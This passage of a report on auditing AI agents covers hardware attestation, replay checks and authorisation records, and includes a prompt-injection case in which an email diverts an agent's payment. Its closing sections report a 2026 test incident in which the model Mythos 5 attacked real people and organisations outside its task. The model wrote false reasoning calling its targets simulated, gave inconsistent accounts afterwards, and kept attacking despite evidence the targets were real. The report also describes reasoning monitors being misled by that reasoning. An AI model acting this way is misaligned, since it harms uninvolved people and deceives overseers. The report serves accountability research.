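The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model. According to the paper's table, generating 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. These prices suggest that the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran without a GPU rather than because of the protection itself. The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that is the ratio between the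 ordinary cores and the GPU.

Newer hardware can avoid most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with and without protection. Protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1% to 3%, but it slowed some common configurations by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They did not measure how secure the protection is or how long attestation takes.

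An attested score is only as informative as the test that produced it. The score also doesn't cover the harness, prompt and tools that someone later adds to the model to make an agent.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that a credential for what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. An agent that leaks a file after following instructions on a malicious web page may also be running exactly the code that the customer approved.

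In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a system that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before the agent acts. When an attacker secretly replaced the model, the system detected the change in 100% of trials, compared with 0% when it was not used. The replacement model did the task normally, so its behaviour did not reveal the change. The comparisons did not help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. The agents resisted it in 52% of trials both with and without the comparisons.

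Nguyen and Husain simulated all the organisations in a single program, so the 100% doesn't show that the system would catch a dishonest operator. The checks were comparisons made inside that program, not signed reports from a separate machine. They also released a package that uses signed reports, but the agent's own host computer generates them, and they acknowledge that a compromised host can send false reports without the package detecting it.

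An agent can also change after it is measured. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that an agent can acquire new tools while its program stays the same, so a valid attestation may describe an agent that could do much less than the current one. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the full tool list in the agent's certificate and checking it against the current list at each access request. Any new tool then invalidates the certificate until someone approves the change.

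Even an agent that works as intended can receive false inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between showing that a program ran correctly and showing that its data came from a particular source. A TEE can help with both. It can show that an agent fetched New York's weather from a particular website, but not that it was raining in New York. Similarly, an attested agent may accurately record an invoice that a supplier made up.

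When code is proprietary, a customer can check that its hash matches the approved one without knowing what the program does. Bicakci considers a funding agency that hides its scoring rules so applicants can't write proposals to please the model. The agency could give an applicant a signed record showing that the approved model and rules processed the original proposal, but only an auditor with access to the rules could judge whether they were fair. Jin and colleagues handle proprietary code by making the guardrail public and keeping the agent secret, so their users can inspect only the guardrail.

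### Attesting behaviour as well as code

Since approved code can misbehave, some researchers try to attest what an agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS (not the Aegis gateway described earlier), which protects shared scientific computing clusters, where a hijacked agent still has all its user's permissions.

Each agent starts with a signed profile listing the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system's kernel watches the agent's file, network and program activity. Every second, it sends a signed bundle of evidence to a central verifier, which compares the bundle with the profile. The verifier can then slow, suspend or shut down the agent. It also compares agents with each other, because one agent might leave data in a shared folder for another to send out.

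AEGIS detected all four types of attack in three trials each, typically in half a second. Between 50 and 519 bytes had already left by then, and a faster attack could have sent far more. It raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. In a separate controlled test without its optional list of known malicious instructions, the system missed one of the four attacks. This weakens the paper's argument that declared limits are harder to evade than lists of known attacks.

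This kind of attestation resembles Gupta's receipts more than a processor's report, because software signs the evidence. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the monitor and the cluster's scheduling system are trustworthy. A cluster's administrators can reasonably rely on the evidence to police their users' agents, but an outsider has to trust the administrators. The evidence also can't show a breach of any rule that the profile omits. For example, an agent whose profile lets it email anyone would still be compliant if it emailed a newspaper.

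### Running the model again

An outsider who doesn't want to rely on special hardware can repeat the computation. In 2010, Andreas Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Accountable Virtual Machines that did this for ordinary software. They ran a program in a virtual machine that logged all its inputs, then replayed the log on a trusted copy. If the copy produced different outputs, the original program had misbehaved. They used the method to detect cheating in a multiplayer game.

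Language models are harder to replay because computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends partly on how many other users' requests the server is processing at the same time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its top-ranked token.

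These differences are rare for any single token. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the number of simultaneous requests changed 0.32% to 0.59% of tokens for two Llama models. But each token depends on the ones before it, so a single change can alter everything that follows. If changes occurred independently at a rate of 0.4%, a 300-token reply would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one.

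Providers can prevent this. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens in the usual way, then recomputes them in a fixed order before releasing them. If a token differs, the system goes back and corrects it. Karvonen and colleagues note that when the model, software and hardware are fixed, a verifier can run the model once and check for an exact match. Because verifiers often have different hardware from the provider, Karvonen and colleagues also developed a statistical check.

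### Statistical checks of which model ran

The check by Karvonen and colleagues relies on the way that many systems choose tokens. The model gives each possible token i a score, ℓᵢ. The system adds random noise gᵢ, scaled by a setting T called the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The noise looks random but comes from a starting number called a seed. A verifier with the same seed and model can therefore reproduce it. For each position in the reply, the verifier works out which token it would have chosen, v, and compares it with the token the provider reported, c:

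difference = z_v − z_c

The difference is zero if the tokens match, as they did more than 98% of the time in honest runs. Otherwise, it measures how far the reported token was from being selected. The verifier limits the effect of extreme values, averages the differences over many tokens, and flags the provider if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

Within 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly distinguished the real model from a compressed version with 4-bit weights, a common way to save money. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, the method had difficulty distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when honest runs came from two types of GPU.

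The provider does no extra computation, and the verifier can process a finished reply several times faster than the provider generated it. But the verifier needs a trusted copy of the model, which rules out most outsiders if the model is proprietary. Some statistical tests do not require a copy, but they need samples from a trusted version of the model and leave the provider more freedom to deviate.

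These checks are best at catching a provider that consistently runs the wrong model. Zhou uses standard sampling arithmetic to calculate that if 50 randomly chosen replies all pass, we can be 99% confident that at most about 9% of all replies would fail. If 500 pass, the limit drops to 0.9%, but a provider could still substitute another model for one important request. The calculation also assumes that the provider can't recognise the test prompts and treat them differently.

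Zhou tested how consistently nine models from seven providers reproduced their own output. On a scale where 1 means identical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 only 0.169. For a model like Kimi, a simple comparison of texts can't distinguish a substitution from ordinary variation. When agents work in sequence, an agent that can't be verified can also limit what replay proves about later ones. If nobody can verify the second agent in a chain, replaying the third shows only that it correctly processed an input of unknown origin.

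Even a perfect replay shows only that the named model would produce this text from the recorded input. Records of effects are needed to show whether the harness acted on the text.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that lets others check that a computation was done correctly without repeating it or seeing its private inputs. A provider could use one to prove that a model with a particular hash produced a reply, without revealing the weights, and the customer wouldn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

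The main obstacle is computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and another that needs 803 seconds of proving per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. At the second rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

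Zhou gives a much lower figure of about 120 seconds per interaction for another scheme, BAID. Nguyen and Husain describe BAID as proving which program an agent runs, so the figure probably doesn't include the time needed to prove all the model's calculations.

| Method | Reported cost | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attested guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | 25% to 38% slower; machine costs 18.5 times as much | Amazon, and any outside model provider |
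| Attested evaluation without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU | Amazon, and the quality of the test |
| Protected GPU (Asad and Grunseid) | 1% to 3% slower if well configured | Intel and Nvidia |
| Statistical check (Karvonen and colleagues) | No extra computing for the provider; verifier reruns a sample | The verifier's copy of the model, and the choice of sample |
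| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's output | 13 to 44 minutes per token for small models | The cryptography and the software that implements it |

Based on these figures, protected GPUs are the only method that could cover every reply from a large proprietary model with little overhead. According to Bicakci, Microsoft already offers such a service, but Zhou notes that most companies that sell access to models do not.

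### When the hardware fails

Users of protected hardware depend on its manufacturers, and recent research has made this dependence harder to accept. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October on TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers with physical access to servers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD machines. On Intel machines, these included secret attestation keys, even when the machines were fully up to date and still had trusted status. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use such keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection and run AI workloads without a TEE. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

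TEE.fail is one of several such attacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how WireTap, disclosed four weeks earlier, forged attestation reports that passed Intel's own verification software. WireTap's researchers recommended that networks restrict who can join as a trusted machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists two more attacks from 2025 and 2026, BadRAM and Battering RAM. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that attackers could use software alone to undermine reports from the first generation of these AMD processors, even when the reports described the machine as up to date.

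A customer can't distinguish a report forged with a stolen key from a genuine one. This is especially serious for accountability, since customers usually want a report mainly because they distrust the operator, and an operator with its own servers has physical access to them. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to defeat attackers with physical access, but TEE.fail undermines that defense on the Intel and AMD systems they suggest as alternatives to Amazon's.

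Attestation is more convincing when the agent runs in the data centre of a company with no stake in the dispute, though the customer then has to trust that company to control who can reach the machines. A report is also better evidence if it was registered with an outside log on the day the processor signed it than if it first appears during a dispute. Someone who steals a signing key later can't backdate a forged report in that log.

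Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running an evaluation separately on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to trust. An attacker would then have to break several systems to forge all the results. But every system would hold a copy of the model and the test data, so an attacker could steal both by breaking any one system.

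## Can records show who authorised an action and who is responsible?

An agent can run exactly the code that a customer approved and still make a payment that nobody authorised. To show that someone authorised a payment, an operator needs a record of a permission that covers that payment.

Suppose Dana, a bookkeeper, uses an agent to pay her firm's bills. The agent shows her an invoice from Marsh Printing, and she approves a payment of £4,800 to the account ending 1142. Before sending the money, the agent reads an email that appears to come from Marsh and gives new bank details. It sends the £4,800 to the new account, ending 9073, which belongs to a fraudster.

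### How an authorisation server issues a grant

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft by employees of AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, explain how to use the OAuth standard for agents. If Dana's firm followed the draft, she would give permission like this:

1. The agent sends Dana's browser to the authorisation server.
2. Dana logs in, ideally with a passkey, and approves the access that the agent has requested.
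3. The server returns a code to the agent. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token, which carries the grant.
4. The agent presents the token to the payment service. The service checks the token's signature, or asks the authorisation server whether the token is still active, and then decides whether to allow the request.

The token identifies the agent, the user it acts for, the service it may contact and the scope of the permission. The draft forbids giving the language model access to the token, because a malicious web page could make the model reveal it. The harness has to keep the token instead.

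An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, without a user, so a token alone doesn't show that a person approved anything. The policy in Zhao's email case therefore counts only grants that a signed-in person approved.

### When the recipient changes after approval

The payment service in this example is a gateway. Whether it stops the diverted payment depends on how much detail the grant contains.

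| What Dana's grant covers | Gateway's decision on the payment to 9073 | What an auditor can establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Making payments | Allow | The agent had permission to make payments |
| One payment of £4,800 | Allow | Dana approved the amount |
| One payment of £4,800 to account 1142 | Refuse | The agent tried to pay an account that Dana had not approved |

With either of the first two grants, the agent has valid permission and the fraudster gets the money. Only the third grant is bound to all the arguments that matter here.

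A server can bind a grant to an action's arguments with a hash. Let r be the request that Dana approves:

r = (payee account, amount, currency, invoice number)

The server signs a grant containing Dana's identity, the agent's identity, H(r), an expiry time and a unique identifier. When the agent submits a request r′, the gateway checks the signature, the agent's identity and the expiry time. It also checks that nobody has used the identifier before, since otherwise the agent could pay the same invoice twice. It then computes H(r′) and refuses the payment unless this equals H(r). The closed mandates in Google's AP2 scheme tie a payment to a checkout in a similar way.

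The arguments in r must be the ones that determine the effect. If r contained the name "Marsh Printing" instead of an account number, the agent could look up the account after Dana's approval, find the fraudster's details and still pass the check.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend a related device called a transaction token. An access token usually works for many transactions, so a thief who found one in a log file could use it to make a different payment. A service can exchange the access token for a transaction token that works for only one transaction and becomes invalid if anyone changes details such as the amount. Changing the recipient invalidates the token only if the issuer included the recipient in it.

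The issuer creates the transaction token when the agent or a tool makes the exchange, which may be after the user's approval. If the agent has already replaced 1142 with 9073, the token will protect the wrong account number unless the issuer checks that number against what Dana approved.

Munoz's *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026) proposes an addition to the draft that would make such changes visible. A signed "Permit" commits to the exact bytes of the authorised request, and a paired "Closure Record" commits to the recorded hash of the request that was sent. If the recipient changed in between, the hashes should differ. But this comparison relies on whoever wrote the Closure Record having hashed the request actually sent, so an auditor should also check the account number in the bank's records. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) would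 put the approval receipt and the execution records for each action in a single certificate, which would at least save the auditor from matching them up.

### What AIMS requires

By September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE) had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a document called AI Identity Management System (AIMS). The September version seems to be the latest. The passages Zhao quotes from it also appear in the July draft.

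AIMS says that confirmations in the agent's own interface, such as Dana clicking "confirm" in a chat window, "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must tie the click to a grant from the authorisation server. For example, the server could send a notification to an authenticator app on Dana's phone and issue the grant when she accepts. This gives the approval an independent record, unless the same team runs the agent and the server. The July draft acknowledges that the process needs more design work for approvals in the middle of a task.

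AIMS also requires tamper-evident audit logs with at least seven fields. For the diverted payment, an entry might look like this:

| Required field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | bill-agent |
| User or system it acts for | Dana |
| Resource or tool | Payment service |
| Action and authorisation decision | Create payment: allowed |
| Time and correlation identifier | 14:05, tx-881 |
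| Risk assessment that influenced the decision | Normal |
| Any revocation or remedy, and its cause | None |

A payment to the correct account could have produced the same entry. The required fields include the action but not its arguments, so they omit the recipient, the amount and the invoice number. For an email, they would omit the recipient and the attachment's hash. Zhao points out this gap and suggests adding the arguments to the minimum fields. OWASP, a software security organisation, already asks operators to log the arguments in its list of agent risks.

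The second field can also mislead. It shows that the agent was acting for Dana, but not that she approved this payment.

Operators can log more than the minimum, and an auditor should check whether they did. The July draft advises services to log an identifier or hash for each token instead of the whole token. This is sensible for security, but a token's hash doesn't reveal the recipient, so a service that follows the advice has to log the recipient separately.

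An operator that claims to comply with AIMS may therefore be unable to show that anyone approved a payment's recipient. AIMS is still a draft, so its requirements create no legal duties. Each operator also defines its own policies and compliance criteria.

### What the approver understood

Suppose instead that the fraudulent email arrives before Dana's approval. The agent shows her an invoice with the account number ending in 9073, she approves it, and the server binds the grant to that number. Every check passes. The records support the true claim that Dana approved this payment, even though she thought she was paying Marsh.

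A grant cannot show what Dana thought, and it may not show what she saw. Her phone might have displayed only "Marsh Printing, £4,800" even though the hash also covered an account number. An operator can fix this by having the approval screen show every argument the hash covers and by storing a copy of what it displayed. The copy could support a claim about what was displayed, but Dana may not have read the screen.

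People who review a machine's work also tend to accept its suggestions without enough scrutiny (automation bias). More frequent approvals could make this worse. If an agent makes 300 payments a day and each takes 20 seconds to review properly, the reviewer needs 100 minutes a day. Many reviewers would start clicking "approve" after much less than 20 seconds. Otsuka and colleagues judge that approvals by notification cannot keep up with autonomous agents.

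Zhao therefore prefers to have a person approve a limited batch of actions at once. A batch approval can be as checkable as separate approvals. If Dana approves a list of 40 payments with their account numbers and amounts, the server can bind the grant to all 40, and the gateway can check each payment against the list.

If Dana instead approves a batch defined by a rule, such as "any invoice from our usual suppliers up to £5,000", the agent chooses the account numbers. The records could then support the claim that every payment fell within limits that a person approved, but not that a person approved every recipient. By the authorisation corollary, no sound rule could return "supported" for the stronger claim.

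The case for batches is untested, because Zhao does not measure how carefully people review either kind of request. Batches could also make errors harder to notice, such as one wrong account number in a list of 40. A reasonable compromise is to use listed batches for routine payments and require separate approval for any new payee or change of bank details. The reviewer would then see few individual requests, and most would deserve attention.

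An operator could test whether reviewers check payments by occasionally inserting one with a wrong account number and recording whether the reviewer rejects it. If reviewers rejected all of 60 such payments, the operator could say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 5% of these errors, provided the planted errors resemble real ones and the reviewers can't recognise the test. This would be better evidence of attention than thousands of logged clicks.

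### Independent evidence at the point of action

Dana was wrong about whose account it was. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) argues in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that agents should have to produce independent evidence of facts like this before taking high-risk actions. Doctors already work under similar rules. To prescribe a controlled drug, a doctor needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence. A different authority vouches for each, and nobody has to monitor the doctor's reasoning.

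In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent cannot carry out a high-risk action itself. Applied to Dana's payment, the process would work as follows:

1. The agent tells a "governance hub" that it wants to pay Marsh. The hub returns a random identifier for this intended action and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks each outside source for a signed statement. For example, a bank might confirm that the account belongs to Marsh. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
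3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and makes sure that nothing is missing. It then applies a fixed policy and refuses by default.
4. If the policy allows the payment, the hub makes it or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. It records the evidence and decision in a tamper-evident log.

The agent carries the statements but can't forge them because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys. In the paper's software example, an agent may release new code only if the tests pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two people have approved it, no review comments remain open, and a security scan has found no serious vulnerabilities. Three separate services provide this evidence.

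This design could have stopped the payment to 9073 even though Dana approved it, because the bank would not have confirmed that the account belonged to Marsh. It would also let an auditor verify a new claim, that a bank confirmed the account holder before every payment. The auditor would need the signed confirmations and evidence that no payment could bypass the hub.

In the paper's examples, however, the signed statement about a drug interaction contains the identifier and the result, but not the drug or the patient. The statement about software tests doesn't identify the code that passed them. An agent might therefore ask about one drug and prescribe another under the same identifier. As with the changed-recipient problem, the hub could fix the arguments when it issues the identifier, and each source could include them in the statement it signs.

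Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. A source could sign a false statement, or the facts could change before the statement expires, for example if an authority revokes a doctor's licence. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each satisfy the policy. The paper presents a prototype and worked examples but no measurements, and Salfeld-Nebgen expects the overhead to be worthwhile mainly for high-stakes actions.

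### Identity, authority and cause in a chain of agents

The cases so far involve one agent acting for one person. In a longer chain, the party with permission to act may not be the one that caused the harm.

Suppose Dana lets her agent pay any approved supplier up to £5,000. The agent gives the Marsh invoice to a sub-agent, which requests Marsh's bank details from a third-party tool. The tool returns the account ending 9073, and the sub-agent sends the payment to that account.

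| Party | Evidence of identity | Authority | Part in the wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Login at the authorisation server | May approve the firm's payments | Set limits that did not specify accounts |
| Main agent | Its own credential | May pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 | Delegated the task without requiring a check |
| Sub-agent | Its own credential, or the main agent's if they share one | May pay this invoice | Sent the money |
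| Lookup tool | Its vendor's certificate | None over the firm's money | Supplied the wrong account number |

The sub-agent's valid credential shows that it had permission to pay, but not that it caused the error. The tool did most to cause the error, and could do so without permission to pay anyone.

Even the identities in a record may be unclear. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of a model (its trained weights), an agent (a model set up with particular instructions and tools), a workload (one running copy) and a delegation (what someone has authorised it to do). A workload credential can show which running program contacted the bank, but it looks the same whether the program is following Dana's instructions or a fraudster's. Otsuka and colleagues also cite industry figures showing that 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% rely on shared keys.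 If Dana's two agents shared a key, the bank could not tell which had sent the payment.

Records of authority are better developed, at least for short chains of delegation. In 2025, South and colleagues argued for "authenticated delegation", which would let others verify who authorised an agent to act. According to Nian and colleagues in *Auditable Agents*, the proposal uses signed delegation tokens and machine-readable policies. It covers the authorisation but not everything the agent does afterwards.

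In a longer chain, each delegation should narrow the permission and never widen it. If A₀ is the set of actions that Dana permits, A₁ the main agent's permissions and A₂ the sub-agent's, then:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂

An auditor who has all the grants can check this. In Dana's case, the check would pass even though the money went to the wrong account, because paying a supplier's invoice of £4,800 was within everyone's limits.

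In practice, the auditor may not have all the grants. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single delegation well but has no adequate way to link several. The July draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes how an agent can exchange a token for access to another organisation's services, but only recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain. The WIMSE group's agenda for the July 2026 IETF meeting included proposals for new work on tracking each delegation and on making human authorisation something a service can check. According to another draft submitted to the IETF, existing audit systems often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what or how permissions changed.

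Whether an organisation can get linked records also depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that governs every agent can require them all to keep linked records. Dana's firm cannot require this of the company that runs the lookup tool, so it would have to negotiate access to the tool's logs in the contract.

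### Finding the cause

Records tend to document the last step in a chain best. Nian and colleagues report that the Aegis gateway recorded which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. For Dana's payment, such a record would identify the sub-agent but might omit the tool that misled it.

An investigator can try to infer the missing links from the logs. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that relations taken directly from a log stay closer to the evidence, while inferred relations can reveal dependencies that nobody recorded. If the sub-agent's log links its payment request to the tool's reply, the investigator has direct evidence of where the account number came from. If the log shows only that the two events happened a second apart, the investigator has to guess that they are linked, though the guess may be a good one.

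An investigator can also rerun the task with one thing changed, such as the correct account number in the tool's reply. If the agent pays Marsh in the new run, this suggests that the tool's reply made the difference. But according to the survey, such runs are alternative continuations and not part of the original history. Since a language model can respond differently to the same input, the investigator would need to repeat both versions several times.

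There may also be several causes. The payment would have gone to the right account if the tool had been correct, if the main agent had required a check, or if Dana had specified the account. Records can help establish each cause, but they can't show which one is most to blame.

### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes there are no logs, such as when someone pastes a report written by several agents into an email without any record of which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signature in each agent's writing.

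A language model gives every possible next token a score before choosing one. This method slightly raises some scores and lowers others, in a pattern set by the agent's own secret key and the preceding words. A reader can't see the effect, but someone with the key can detect it in a long enough passage.

To find out who wrote what, an auditor needs a registry of all the agents' keys. For each token j and agent a, the auditor computes a value xⱼ(a) that measures how well the token fits that agent's pattern. One token reveals little, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens starting at position t:

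f(t, a) = (1/w) · [xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)]

The agent with the highest average is the likely author. A change in the size of its lead over the others suggests that a new author has taken over, so the auditor divides the text there and assigns each segment to an agent.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent using only the text. GPT-5-mini, which had no keys, correctly attributed 19% to 32%. In each test, the best older watermarking method with separate keys for each agent was only 2 to 7 percentage points behind the new one. The signature did not significantly affect a small Llama model's accuracy on two sets of maths problems.

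Identifying which agent was at fault is much harder. The researchers tested this on a different collection of transcripts, in which people had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step of the decisive error. A language model then had to identify both, using one of three procedures.

| Transcript | Right agent, without tracing | Right agent, with tracing | Right step, with tracing |
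|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35% to 54% | 33% to 54% | 10% to 24% |
| Agents' names removed | 0% to 4% | 22% to 24% | 4% to 15% |
| Boundaries between messages corrupted | 25% to 34% | 35% to 37% | 2% to 19% |

Tracing helped considerably when the names were missing, but it still identified the wrong agent in more than three-quarters of cases. These figures can't be compared with the 82% to 87%, which measured authorship on different data. The results for intact transcripts are probably more important for accountability. Even with every name present, the best procedure identified the right agent only about half the time, so someone with a complete record of who wrote what would still have to do most of the work of finding the fault.

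The method also assumes that agents honestly apply their own keys. The paper doesn't test attempts to remove or forge the signatures, and heavy rewriting weakens them. An operator that holds all the keys could make one agent's text look like another's. Tracing could therefore help organisations that cooperate in an investigation, but it would be weak evidence against an operator that wanted to shift the blame. It also can't show where the content of a text came from. If the sub-agent copied the wrong account number from the lookup tool into a report, the signature would identify the sub-agent as the author.

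### Why the facts do not settle legal responsibility

Even if an auditor had every record from Dana's chain and could establish exactly what each party did, it would still be unclear who should bear the loss. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Agents are not legal persons, so the candidates are Dana, her firm, the agent's vendor, the tool's vendor and the bank.

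Who is responsible depends on matters outside the logs, such as the terms of the contracts, banks' legal duties, and whether a careful firm would have checked the account. Two firms with identical payment records could face different legal outcomes if only one had a contract that made the tool's vendor liable for wrong bank details.

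## Can records show why an agent acted, or that it is safe?

Suppose investigators have every record of Dana's payment. They know that the sub-agent sent £4,800 to account 9073 and that the lookup tool supplied the number, but not why the sub-agent used it. The sub-agent may have had nothing to compare the number with, or it may have detected that older invoices gave a different one and continued anyway to finish the task. The tool calls and the bank statement would be the same in both cases. A sound rule that uses only those records must therefore return "undecidable" for a claim about the reason, by the lemma that Zhao applies to missing actions.

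An agent's reasons help predict what it will do next. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each attacked an outsider. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A log of completed attacks would be empty for both, but GPT-5.5 seems more likely to attack if those obstacles were removed.

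An investigator can test a claim about an agent's reasons more easily by restating it as a claim about what the agent would have done in different circumstances. For example, "It refused the refund because the receipt was too old" implies that the agent would have paid if the receipt had been recent, and the investigator can test this by running the agent again with a recent receipt. The restated claim is only about what the output depended on, not whether the agent intended anything.

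### What the transcripts established in the July 2026 incident

The best-documented attempt so far to work out why an agent misbehaved followed a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack the maintainer of a real software project who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

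AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. This first sign of trouble came from outside the agent's own record.

The transcripts then showed what the model had done and to whom. They also contained its written reasoning, in which it called the people it was attacking "personas" and said they were simulated. Investigators could therefore be sure that the model wrote this and that it was false, but they could not tell from the transcripts whether the statement contributed to the attack.

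Anthropic had already concluded too much from statements like these. In July, it reported three other incidents in which its models had attacked real systems, and said the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what the model had said.

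### Asking the agent afterwards

Asking an agent why it acted is the easiest way to investigate its reasons, but the answer is a new output with its own causes, including the wording of the question and the model's prediction of who will read it.

Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic asked it about one of the earlier incidents. It was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply. An internal research model readily said that its reasoning had been biased. That may have been accurate, or the model may just have agreed with its questioner.

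Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models whether the maintainer in the AISI incident was real, and checked the replies for 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants. But a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file.

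Every model produced some invalid arguments, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. The further it had got with the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

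Explanations a model gives after acting are therefore poor evidence of what caused the action. They are better evidence of what the model can infer from the information available to it, and investigators can compare that with what the model does.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This is better evidence than a later explanation because it was written at the time of the action and can influence that action. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the output.

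Written reasoning can fail this test by leaving things out. Järviniemi and colleagues reran the incident with several models and looked at the runs in which each one attacked. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of these runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, a reader can't tell whether the model never considered such harm or considered it without writing it down. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so written records are likely to leave out more of it.

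Written reasoning can also be biased. Anthropic took the tool outputs from an earlier Mythos 5 incident and showed each one, without its context, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies were much more likely than the model in the original run to read the outputs as signs of a real system. This comparison is a little unfair, because the original prompt stated that there was no internet access, which gave the model some reason to expect a simulation. But in several places the model responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether or not the system was real. This suggests that the question made little difference to its plan.

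Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations, the only evidence here that doesn't come from the model's own words. The activations "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated.

These failures affect anyone who relies on written reasoning to supervise agents. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. They caught the other incidents. The monitor treated the agent's own account as if it had been independently confirmed, much like the readers in *Hearsay* who overrated their evidence.

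### Replays that change one condition at a time

A replay tests an agent's stated reason by changing the condition that reason refers to. If Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because it believed the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made it stop.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They took the transcript to a point just before the attack and condensed it into a summary. Agents on long tasks routinely continue from summaries like this when the full transcript gets too long.
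2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tool results so that nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

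After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every observed run.

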